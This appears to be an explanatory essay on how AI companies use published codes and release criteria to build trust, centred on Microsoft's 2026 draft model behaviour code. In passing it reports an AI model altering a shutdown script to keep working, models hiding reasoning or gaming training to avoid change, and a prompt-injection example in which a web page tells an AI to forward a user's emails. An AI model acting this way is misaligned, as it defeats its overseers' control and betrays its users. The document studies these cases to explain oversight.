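# Published codes of conduct and publication criteria at AI companies

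## The proposal and the reasoning behind it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish documents about their own conduct. Some of these documents state general values, while others list rules the company undertakes to follow or the considerations it uses to decide whether to make a research result or a model public. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) reported that by April 2020 more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had publicly stated principles. Outsiders rarely see how such a company works from day to day, but they can compare its actions with what it has published.

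The proposal that competing developers could use such documents to earn one another's trust comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). All three authors gave their affiliation as OpenAI, one of the competitors. They argue that trust depends on openness about beliefs, actions and plans, and that several groups need it: users choosing a product, governments overseeing safety-critical systems, and developers who want to know whether their rivals follow the same norms. The paper suggests that companies can provide it by publicising the principles and processes behind their decisions, and by explaining why they publish research or release models. It also mentions plain accounts of how systems work, laboratory visits by outsiders, and detailed scrutiny of single systems, for instance through rewards for people who find flaws.

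The list takes up one sentence. Askell and colleagues do not specify what a statement of principles should contain or who should check that a company keeps to it. They spend most of the paper explaining why competitors would gain from openness, and their argument also shows when openness would achieve little.

### Codes, decisions and secrets

A *code of ethics* states general values, such as fairness or safety, without settling what a company must do in a given case. A *code of conduct* sets concrete standards of behaviour, specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company met them. Many organisations use the two names interchangeably, so a document's title does not reliably show which kind it is.

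Brundage and colleagues point out that a more specific code can earn more trust because it is "more falsifiable," meaning that evidence could show that the company broke it. Their list of claims that a developer might make includes both vague and specific ones. A promise to act in line with society's interests is compatible with almost anything the company later does. But if the company promises to work with qualified third parties to assess the risks and benefits of publishing a system, people can ask who the third parties were and when they met. If there were none, it will be clear that the company broke its promise.

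Real commitments often fall between a code of ethics and a code of conduct. In its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities rather than skill at one task) before OpenAI did. The pledge names an action, which a code of ethics usually does not. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was value-aligned and close enough to count, so an outsider would have trouble proving a breach.

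A *publication decision* is a choice to publish, delay, shorten or withhold a research result, together with its code and data. A *release decision* is a choice about who may use a model, from a few selected partners to anyone who downloads it, and in what form. The two decisions are separate, so a company may describe a model in a paper without releasing it, or sell access to a model while publishing almost nothing about how it works. A company's *publication criteria* are the reasons it states for either decision. Askell and colleagues cited OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2, then under way, as an experiment in responsible publication.

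A *trade secret* is commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner keeps it secret. Publication permanently ends that protection, so a company has a lawful reason to omit trade secrets when it explains its decisions, but it could also cite that reason to hide other information.

Nobody in this literature claims that a code is enough. Brundage and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where passengers rely on technology, law and institutions and pay little attention to the manufacturer's safety publicity. They call codes "far from sufficient" because most are far removed from specific cases and not reliably enforced. They do see limited value in a code, because a company that publishes one has conceded in advance that it can fairly be judged by it.

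### Why competitors may spend too little on safety

Askell and colleagues use "responsible development" for work that keeps the risk of harm to users and society acceptably low. It includes testing a system for safety and security and assessing its likely social effects before release, as well as being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. All of this takes money and time. It may also limit a product's performance, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed, or reduce revenue, as when a company declines to build a lucrative product.

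Companies in most industries bear such costs because unsafe products cost them more in lost customers, damages and fines. Askell and colleagues accept that AI companies also face these pressures but argue that they are weaker, for several reasons. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, so they cannot pay more for a safe one. Developers and regulators are also poor at predicting how a model will fail. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant kept in jail because of a biased risk score, and a company has less reason to prevent harm it will not pay for. Finally, few rules in 2019 addressed AI specifically.

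Competition makes matters worse. Suppose that coming first is worth more than coming second, and that a company can move faster by shifting money out of safety testing. If one company cuts its testing, it improves its chances of winning and lowers its rivals' chances, which gives them a reason to cut too. If all of them cut equally, each ends up roughly where it started, but with riskier products. They would all have preferred that nobody cut, but any company that held back alone would have been at a disadvantage. Social scientists call this a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting.

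Such problems between companies can be good for the public. A price war is an example, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end it. A race to cut safety is different because it harms third parties, as pollution does. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies do not race in this way, even though they gain a great deal from reaching the market early. They answer that regulation, liability and market forces already make safety failures expensive for drug companies, which limits how far any of them can cut safety. They think self-regulation could also help, citing the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

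All of this assumes that being first is an advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. Companies that come later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars hold that this advantage is often larger than the advantage of being first. The authors therefore present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which there is at least a moderate reward for speed.

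Developers have voiced the same worry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter on the danger that late-stage development will become a race without time for adequate precautions, and recommends joint safety research as one way to avoid this. There is less evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a two-player game. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

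The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful under a 90 per cent maximum than under 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held. In an unplanned analysis, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also went with more Unsafe choices, but that result was less certain, despite its place in the title. The effect of race position after two Safe moves was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The finding about opponents matters more for the proposal. If people cut corners because they have seen a rival do it, then credible evidence that the rival is being careful should help. However, the players were individuals playing for small sums, and a company with a board, investors and lawyers may behave differently.

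### The cooperation game

Askell and colleagues use a simple game to make the point about evidence precise. Two companies each choose whether to cooperate, by keeping investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, or to defect, by letting it fall below that level. Cooperating companies still compete in everything else. Four numbers describe what one company can expect. The values below are made up for illustration.

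| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The company cooperates** | *a* = 6 | *b* = 0 |
| **The company defects** | *c* = 5 | *d* = 3 |

So *a* is the payoff when both are careful and *d* the payoff when neither is. A company that is careful while its rival cuts corners gets *b*, and one that cuts corners while its rival is careful gets *c*. Let *p* be the company's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then the better choice when

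*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

The left side is the average payoff from cooperating, weighted by how likely each response from the rival is, and the right side is the same average for defecting. With the numbers in the table, the condition becomes 6*p* > 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 0.75. The company therefore does better on average by cooperating only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that its rival will cooperate too.

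Now suppose the company's confidence is 0.6. Cooperating is worth 3.6 on average and defecting 4.2, so it defects. The rival then publishes a code of conduct and explains several release decisions under it, which raises the company's confidence to 0.8. Cooperating is now worth 4.8 and defecting 4.6, so the company cooperates, even though the payoffs are the same and no regulator has stepped in. This is the case for openness in its simplest form. A company that publishes benefits indirectly, because its disclosures change its rival's estimate and may lead the rival to be more careful.

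Askell and colleagues derive five factors from the inequality. Cooperation becomes more attractive as trust (*p*) rises, as the gains from mutual care (*a*) rise, and as the loss from being careful alone shrinks (a higher *b*). It also becomes more attractive as the payoff from exploiting a careful rival (*c*) and the payoff when both cut corners (*d*) fall. A footnote to the paper's list of factors gives the directions for *b* and *c* the wrong way round, so the inequality is the one to rely on.

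How much a company must trust its rival before it cooperates depends on the payoffs. If *b* rises from 0 to 2, perhaps because customers have begun to reward a careful company even when it comes second, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.5. A company with confidence of 0.6 would then cooperate without any new disclosure from its rival. Measures that protect a careful company from loss can therefore replace a good deal of openness.

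Cooperation can also fail because the temptation to defect is too strong. Suppose *c* is 8 instead of 5 and the other numbers in the table stay the same. If the rival cooperates, a company gets 6 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. If the rival defects, it gets 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Defecting is therefore better for the company whatever the value of *p*, and better information about the rival's intentions would not change its choice. Yet both companies would prefer 6 each to 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known collective action problem.

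Openness can still help in another way, if exposure makes defection less rewarding. Suppose that customers, employees or a regulator punish a company when they catch it exploiting a careful rival. A punishment worth 2 or less has no effect on the choice. One worth 3 brings *c* back down to 5 and restores the threshold of 0.75. The effect also depends on whether outsiders punish corner-cutting only when the rival was careful or whenever it occurs. A penalty of 2.5 leaves a threshold of about 0.86 in the first case, where a company can excuse itself by pointing to an equally careless competitor. In the second case, the penalty also lowers *d*, and the threshold is 0.5.

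For this route, the readers who matter are those who can penalise the company. The earlier problem about information applies here too. Customers who cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one will not punish a breach unless the code is specific enough for them to recognise it, or somebody they trust points it out.

Trust can also do harm, in a class of cases that Askell and colleagues set aside in their footnotes. Suppose *b* is 4, *c* is 8 and *d* is 3, so that a company would rather be careful alone than have both companies cut corners. This preference could be sensible if mutual carelessness is dangerous enough. The company then cooperates only while *p* is below one third, because it gains more by cutting corners when its rival is likely to be careful. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, and in it a reassuring code from one developer would make the other less careful.

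The paper acknowledges that its game leaves out a lot. Real companies invest in safety by degrees, and some neglect it by mistake rather than by choosing to defect. The game also assumes that each side fully understands what the other does and says, but in practice it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. This last simplification matters most for published codes, because a vague code can make compliance harder to judge. Limiting the game to a single round, on the other hand, makes cooperation harder to sustain than it is among companies that meet repeatedly, which can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad.

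### What a published promise is worth

In the example, *p* went up because the rival published something. But publishing is easy, and a company with no intention of being careful can put out the same document. How far *p* should rise therefore depends on how many such companies publish. Suppose *p* again starts at 0.6 and every company that means to cooperate publishes a code. If every company that means to defect also publishes one, the code carries no information and *p* stays at 0.6. If half of the would-be defectors publish, *p* rises to 0.75, which only just reaches the threshold. For *p* to reach 0.8, no more than three in eight of them can publish. A code is therefore stronger evidence when companies that don't mean to keep it are more reluctant to publish it. The main thing that could make them reluctant is the risk of being caught breaking it, which is the practical argument for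 a code that outsiders can check.

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when it is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, propose two tests for believing a statement of intent. The first is whether the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. The second is whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. With *c* at 5, a promise to be careful passes the first test because, if the rival believes it and is careful in turn, keeping the promise yields 6 and breaking it yields 5. It fails the second because a company planning to cut corners would make the same promise, since it gets 5 if its rival trusts it and 3 if not. With *c* at 8, the promise fails both tests.

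The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise of the *c* = 5 type gives the listener no information, since an honest and a dishonest speaker would both make it. Farrell and Rabin took the argument seriously but still suspected that talk would help. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. In each round, one member of a pair sent the other a written message saying which move they intended to make, and then both chose. In games of the *c* = 5 type (economists call them *stag hunts*, after two hunters who catch a stag only if both go after it), pairs reached the best joint outcome 86 per cent of the time. Without messages, they did so between 13 and 21 per cent of the time, depending on the payoffs. In the three versions of the game, players had to be about 67, 83 and 88 per cent confident that their partner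 would cooperate before cooperating became the better choice. Results hardly differed between the versions, probably because people who promised to cooperate did so 94 per cent of the time, which was enough for all three.

Charness then ran a prisoner's dilemma in which 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised did so. The listeners were hardly fooled and cooperated just as rarely. People made promises freely in both games but kept them in the one where doing so was in their interest.

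Two further results are reasons for caution about the 86 per cent figure. When Charness had senders choose their move before writing the message, behaviour came closer to what Aumann had predicted. A company that drafts its code around plans it has already settled may be in a similar position. Charness also describes a 1997 experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages, as rival developers do when each publishes a code. The players announced the cooperative move 81 per cent of the time but made it 42 per cent of the time.

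Askell and colleagues ask for explanations of actual decisions as well as statements of principle. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared the effects of words and deeds in an experiment. Some players received a promise from their opponent, while others saw what their opponent had done in the previous round against someone else. In a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 22 per cent of the time with no information, and 40 per cent with either a promise or information about past conduct. In a stag hunt, the figures were 61 per cent with no information, 84 with promises and 76 with past conduct. The researchers had expected deeds to increase cooperation more than words where the conflict of interest was sharpest, but the overall rate of cooperation there was the same with either.

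Promises worked better in this prisoner's dilemma than in the one Charness ran, perhaps because players had less to gain from betrayal. Betraying a cooperative partner raised a player's payoff from 70 to 80 here, compared with 90 to 120 in Charness's Barcelona experiment. The laboratory setting also favored deeds in a way that an AI company would not. The computer in the experiment always reported the previous move truthfully, whereas a developer explaining its own release decisions chooses which ones to explain and what to say about them.

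Evidence from real commitments also supports checking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores sixteen companies on eight promises they had made to the US government, and calls for clearer definitions and ways for the public to verify what companies do. Brundage and colleagues reach a similar position on theoretical grounds. They ask developers for *verifiable claims*, statements precise enough that evidence can count for or against them, and recommend outside audits to supply part of that evidence.

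### Reasons for holding things back

Askell and colleagues reject the idea that companies should publish everything because unverifiable promises are weak. Some systems are easy to misuse, and releasing them makes them available to people who would do so. Training data may include private information about people who never agreed to its publication. A company may also be unable to release its code without exposing proprietary infrastructure. Citing earlier critics of transparency, they add that full openness is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, since a regulator may need only a small part of the record, and the public can have access to a large amount of code without learning who made which decisions.

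Competition law adds a further limit. Brundage and colleagues warn that rivals who exchange unpublished strategic or research plans may attract antitrust scrutiny, even if they do so for safety.

Some theorists think that information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the level of safety it chooses. The highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If there are two teams, each regards the other's success as no better than disaster, and capability and safety both range from 0 to 1, the paper's formulas give a one-half chance of disaster when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The chance is two thirds when each team knows only its own capability or when each knows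 both teams' capabilities.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) softens this conclusion with a later model of races between states. In the model, rivals feel less pressure to race when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

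Both models concern knowledge of how capable a rival is. A code of conduct reveals little about that, since it describes how a company will behave and can leave out how far ahead the company is. Explanations of particular decisions are riskier, because a more convincing explanation is likely to reveal more. A company that says exactly why it is withholding a model tells its competitors something about what the model can do, and may also tell would-be attackers what to look for.

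A developer can have good reasons for silence, but outsiders cannot tell these from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues call developers' concerns about commercial secrets, personal data and misuse justifiable, but observe that problems begin when these concerns give companies a reason to evade scrutiny. They suggest giving independent auditors privileged and secure access to the confidential material, so that the auditors can test a company's claims without making the material public. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. Brundage and colleagues treat paying the auditor and holding it to account as open problems.

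Askell and colleagues suggest that developers increase openness step by step, each responding to the other, instead of all at once. One company might publish its criteria for releasing models. If its rival does the same, it might next explain a past decision under those criteria, and later let an outsider look at the records. In the game, dividing every payoff in the first table by ten leaves the threshold at 0.75, so a company needs as much confidence in its rival for a small step to be worthwhile by itself as for a large one. But a company with confidence of 0.6 that cooperates anyway gives up 0.06 on average, instead of 0.6 with the original payoffs. By taking the small step, it shows good faith and finds out whether the rival returns it, and it can stop if the rival does not.

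The method needs time, and companies must value later rounds more than what they could gain by cheating now. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that very rapid progress would remove both conditions. If one system could put its maker years ahead of everyone else, development would resemble a game played once, and a developer that believed it was close to such a system would have little reason to maintain a reputation built over many rounds.

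## Microsoft's draft code of conduct and its public consultation

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft set of rules for the MAI models, which Microsoft trains itself. Microsoft AI, the division that builds them, published the draft on 14 September 2026 and opened a public consultation with an announcement, *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft runs to 37 pages (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development at the time (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft had already been working on the draft for five to six months (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

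Parts of the draft read like a code of ethics. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes a passage that calls controlling superintelligent AI "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", a statement that no one could show Microsoft had violated. Many other clauses are concrete enough for a code of conduct, but they are rules for models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) describes them as principles for model behaviour. Such a document is a *model behaviour code*, a code of conduct for what an AI model should do.

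Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 about competitors who want to know whether a company will keep testing its systems and delay a risky release. Competitors cannot learn this from a rule that models must accept being switched off.

### Whose instructions come first

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the clauses. Hennis wrote it for Future Prep, a firm that sells training in AI governance. Hennis describes a chain of command in which the code comes first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. Operators are the organisations and individuals that build products on MAI models.

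Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on an MAI model. The bank is the operator and its customers are the users. If the bank tells the model to discuss only its own accounts, the model should do so even when a customer asks for a comparison with another bank. If the bank tells the model to hide some of its activity from auditors, the model should refuse, because the code forbids this and takes precedence over the bank's instructions.

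Microsoft does not need its own tier because it writes the code and can change it. The hierarchy therefore restrains Microsoft's customers far more than Microsoft itself. Hennis reports that the hierarchy does not change legal duties, contracts or the terms of particular services.

Under the code, text that a model encounters while working has no authority by default, including web pages, files, the output of software tools and messages from other AI systems. The rule addresses *prompt injection*, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for any visiting AI to forward the user's emails. The model should treat that instruction as information about the page, not as an order.

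Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the draft also puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence or unchecked autonomy. Hennis reports that an MAI model should let a task fail if completing it would "meaningfully violate" the code.

The word "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. Reuters describes a stricter rule, under which a model must treat any violation as a failure. The two are compatible if a model should abandon a task only for serious breaches but still treat small ones as failures. An outsider who finds that a model committed a small breach while completing a task would need to know which reading Microsoft intends.

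This clause may matter more to rival developers than any other in the draft. Rivals learn something from a promise only if a careless company would be reluctant to make it, and many customers consider a model that gives up on tasks a worse product. Hennis advises companies to warn their service desks that a model refusing to finish a job may be working as designed. A developer that follows such a rule has to accept complaints from these customers. Microsoft does not yet face that drawback, because it does not train its models on the draft.

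### Testing the red lines

Neither operators nor users can switch off the code's red lines. According to Gibson's summary, these cover cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, and resistance to human control.

Anyone who can use a model can test rules about its behaviour by trying to make it break them, whereas checking a rule about how a company runs its meetings would require access to the meetings. Such testing can prove that a model has broken a rule, but not that it never will. A model that broke a rule once in every 100 attempts on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 attempts without a breach. In a product that handles a million similar requests a day, the same model would produce about 10,000 breaches daily.

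The ban on assisting cyberattacks is among the easier ones to test, because a tester can ask for exploit code (software that takes advantage of a security flaw) and see whether the model supplies it. Gibson lists exploit code along with intrusion procedures, target planning and techniques for avoiding detection.

Such a clear rule also stops people with good reasons for asking, such as security staff who write exploit code to test whether their own systems are vulnerable. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published with its first model behaviour code, describes a similar case in which a security firm wants fake phishing emails to train a filter, but scammers could use the same emails. A rule that lets the model consider the purpose of a request would serve the security firm better. But it would also make breaches harder to prove, since the model might have had grounds to accept the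 user's stated purpose.

Fewer people can test the ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction, because a tester needs specialist knowledge to tell a useful answer from a wrong one. Publishing a successful test in full could also spread the information the rule is meant to protect.

The ban on deception is even harder for an outsider to check. Gibson mentions malicious deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or videos of real people. An outsider can show that a model made one, but whether it was malicious depends on what the user meant to do with it and how much of that the model could have known. Gibson also reports a ban on "deceptive, collusive or self-reinforcing mechanisms" for evading human oversight. If two AI agents exchanged unusual messages, an outsider would have to work out whether they were colluding or had settled on an efficient shorthand.

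### Shutdown and correction

Under the draft, models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown. Gibson adds that this applies when the people giving the order are authorised. To prove a breach, a tester must therefore show both that the model resisted and that the person had authority. The tester can easily establish authority by stating at the start of the test who is in charge.

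Outsiders have already run such tests on other models. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. In some runs o3 altered the shutdown script and carried on, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. An MAI model that did the same would break Microsoft's rule, and anyone with access to the model could repeat the experiment.

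Correction is less visible because developers correct a model mainly by retraining it, which happens inside the company. If a model behaved well during training to avoid being changed, Microsoft's researchers might notice, but a customer would not.

The most testable clause Hennis describes covers work that a model does on its own. The work must have an agreed stopping condition, and once the model reaches it, the model may not continue or restart without "renewed authorisation." For example, if a company asks an agent to process 200 invoices and then stop, and the log shows it working on invoice 201 without new permission, the agent broke the rule. Checking this requires no specialist knowledge or judgement about intentions.

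Gibson reports a related rule that models must stay within the bounds operators set and must not expand their goals. The rule depends on how clearly the operator set those bounds. An agent told to repair one fault in a program might find the same fault in a second file and repair that too, which some operators would call thorough and others a breach.

An MAI model may hand parts of its work to other AI systems, which must operate under limits at least as strict as its own and must obey shutdown orders. Without this rule, a model could comply with an order to stop while the other systems carried on. To check compliance, an operator needs the logs of those systems as well as the main model's.

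Hennis reports that under the draft code, models must not obscure the traces of their actions or hide information from human auditors. These records matter because an operator can check a model's account of its work against logs that the model cannot edit. Users rarely have such logs, so they would usually have to rely on the operator.

Models must also make their reasoning visible, according to Gibson. An outsider can check that the reasoning is present and readable, but not that it is complete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The researchers could tell by comparing answers with and without the hints. Nobody has that comparison in ordinary use, so a model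 could break this rule often without anyone noticing.

### Machine consciousness

The draft starts from the principle that people matter more than AI, which must always serve humanity. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, had already made a related argument in an August 2025 essay, urging developers to build AI for people, not to be a person. He worried that systems that merely seem conscious would lead people to campaign for AI rights.

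Suleyman has directed much of this criticism at Anthropic, which trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation 'Dangerous'* (eWeek, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he called the company's decision to include speculation about Claude's possible consciousness "really, really dangerous." *Microsoft AI CEO criticises Anthropic over model 'rights'* (Daws, 2026), published two days after the draft code, reports his warning that training Claude to see itself as conscious could cause alignment failures, in which the model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

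The warning relates to the rules on shutdown because a model that regards itself as a being with interests may have a reason to avoid being switched off. A company that wants models never to resist shutdown would not want to give them that reason. But in the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic treats the question of whether Claude is conscious as unresolved and asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Anthropic's approach depends on a model being able to hold both positions at once, which Suleyman doubts is safe.

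Outsiders could test part of the disagreement by comparing how often models trained in each way resist shutdown. They could not settle the underlying question by interviewing the models, because whether a model says it has feelings or says it has none reflects how its developer trained it to talk about itself.

### Six weeks for comment

The consultation was to run for six weeks, from 14 September to 26 October 2026. Hennis reports that Microsoft was not using the document to train its models when it published the draft, and that a revised version would follow towards the end of the year. Microsoft intends to use that version to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

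Microsoft sought public comment before training a model on the draft code, so it could still change the draft easily. Once a company has trained a model on a set of rules, changing them may mean training it again, which gives the company a reason to resist good suggestions.

Microsoft has not applied the code to current MAI models, so a model that ignores a stopping condition today is not breaking it. The finding is still useful as a baseline. A tester could run current MAI models through a set of tasks, repeat the tasks on the 2027 models, and see whether behaviour had moved towards the code. Some improvement might come from other changes in training, so the tester could also measure behaviour the code does not address, which would help to isolate the code's effect.

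Anyone could respond to the consultation, and Gibson reports that Microsoft intends to incorporate feedback. Microsoft can decide which feedback to use and whether to give reasons, because a company consulting on its own code doesn't have the duties that a United States government agency has when it consults on a new regulation. The agency must normally explain the final rule and respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if it fails to do so.

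As of early December 2026, Microsoft appears to have published neither a revised text nor the responses to its consultation. The revision is not late, since Microsoft promised it only towards the end of the year. When it appears, readers will be able to compare it with the September draft to see which clauses changed, but they will not know why unless Microsoft explains the changes. If Microsoft also published the comments, readers could see which suggestions it rejected. For example, if customers had asked for looser rules and safety researchers for stricter ones, readers could see which group's requests Microsoft had accepted.

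Microsoft has also limited its commitment in another way. According to Hennis, the draft's conclusion calls the code a north star, not a guarantee of how models perform today. If a model breaks a rule in 2027, it will have fallen short of Microsoft's aim, but Microsoft will not necessarily have broken its word. To show that it had, an outsider would need evidence that the company never seriously trained its models to follow the code, and that evidence would be inside Microsoft.

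### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

Microsoft was late to produce this kind of document. Wikipedia's *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* traces the practice to 2023 and names OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution as its main examples. It defines a model specification as a document in which a developer sets out how its language model should behave, including how to rank conflicting instructions and which requests to refuse, and Microsoft's draft fits that definition.

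All three documents apply to the developer's own models, but they differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Microsoft's draft relies heavily on prohibitions and on its chain of command. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes its document as combining background values with "explicit, legible rules." The OpenAI document also has a chain of command, which places OpenAI's rules above the instructions of developers and users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution contains a short list of things Claude must never do, but for most situations it explains the company's reasoning and asks Claude to use good judgement. It covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some models the company trains for specialised purposes.

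These choices affect how easily outsiders can find a breach. If a rule forbids an action, a tester needs to show only that the model took it. If a model is supposed to weigh several considerations, its developer can defend a wide range of answers as reasonable. Anthropic replies that rigid rules fail in unforeseen situations, and that a model which understands the reasons will cope better with them. That may be true, and security staff who cannot get exploit code from an MAI model would probably agree, but this approach still makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company accountable.

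Microsoft invited comments from everyone for a set period. OpenAI treated the Model Spec as a working document from the beginning and invited comments from policymakers, trusted institutions and experts in particular fields, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In August 2025 it also reported a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. OpenAI compared their views on how a model should respond to the Model Spec's requirements. Where the two differed, it made some changes and declined others. OpenAI calls this *collective alignment* and says it is investing in more of it. Surveys reach people who would never answer a consultation, although the company chooses the questions.

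Anthropic has given the general public the smallest role in its current text. Before publishing the January 2026 constitution, it sought comments from outside experts and asked Claude models for their views. In 2023 it had consulted more broadly, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for an AI system, and the researchers trained an experimental model on the result. The exercise showed that a developer can use public input directly in training, but Anthropic did not replace the constitution of its commercial models with the public's rules.

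Microsoft has no record yet of explaining changes to its code, while OpenAI has the longest record. OpenAI keeps dated versions of the Model Spec online with notes on what changed, so readers can find out when a rule was added or removed. It gives general causes for the revisions, such as new capabilities, what it has learned about users' needs, and public feedback, but readers may still be unable to connect a particular change with a particular cause. Anthropic explained its largest change directly. Its 2023 constitution was a list of separate principles, many borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When the company replaced the list in 2026, it said that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways, and that a list of instructions does not give them this understanding.

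An analyst told SiliconANGLE in 2024 that other developers would have to adopt the Model Spec for it to have any real impact. The alternative he described was a "standards war" in which every company promotes its own policies. Microsoft's draft is closer to a standards war, although the documents overlap in places. For example, all three companies want their models to accept human correction. Customers who switch from one company's models to another's have to learn a new set of rules, and testers cannot use one checklist for all of them.

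All three mainly set rules for the model rather than the company. In the clauses on shutdown, deception and dangerous requests, the model is the one that could break the rule. Anthropic's constitution is a partial exception, because in it the company also promises to do things such as explain its reasoning to Claude and seek Claude's feedback. But those promises are made to Claude, and the public can't learn from them when the company will hold a model back.

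A model could follow its code perfectly even if its developer had skipped half of the planned safety tests. The developer would have been lucky, and outsiders could not learn from the code that tests were skipped. Even a developer that tests carefully, delays a release and explains its decision well may find that its model breaks a rule in a situation nobody thought of.

### Models that Microsoft hosts for others

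Hennis's article mainly criticizes the draft's scope. The draft's glossary restricts the code to MAI models, including those that operators deploy, and states that Microsoft's use or hosting of another model does not by itself bring that model under the code. Microsoft offers models from many developers through its cloud business and builds other companies' models into its own products, so a person using a Microsoft product can receive answers from a model the code does not cover.

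Hennis says the code applies to models rather than products. He gives the example of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. It includes MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which the code covers, but it also offers models from other developers, which the code does not cover. He recommends that business customers ask which family of models is behind each feature they buy.

The restriction is reasonable for a model behaviour code. Microsoft decides how to train an MAI model, so it can try to make the model behave as the code requires. It does not control how other companies train their models, so it could not itself keep a promise that every hosted model would accept shutdown in the required way.

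But a host still decides which models to offer, what tests they must pass first, what filters to place around them, and when to withdraw one. Microsoft could publish criteria for all of these decisions without claiming any control over training. For example, it could require every developer whose model it hosts to have a public model behaviour code, or tell customers which of Microsoft's rules a hosted model failed in testing. These rules would apply to Microsoft, so they belong in a document about the company's conduct. The criticism is therefore stronger as an objection to presenting the draft as a code for Microsoft's AI in general than as an argument for adding hosted models to it.

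Microsoft also publishes an Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which sets requirements that all customers of those services must follow in good faith. It restricts what customers do, whereas the draft code covers how MAI models behave. A single incident may breach both codes, for example if an MAI model helps a customer commit fraud.

### The rules for Microsoft itself

Two other documents cover how Microsoft decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) is the company's *safety framework*, a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Some laws now require certain developers to publish one. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* covers Microsoft's wider programme, including reviews before release.

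Microsoft looks for new AI risks through research, conversations with outside experts, incident reports, and *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. It then assesses how severe and how likely each risk is. The framework covers risks that threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and the company's general AI procedures cover the rest. Under the framework, Microsoft keeps a list of "tracked high-risk capabilities." For each one, it works out how the capability could lead to harm and plans its tests accordingly.

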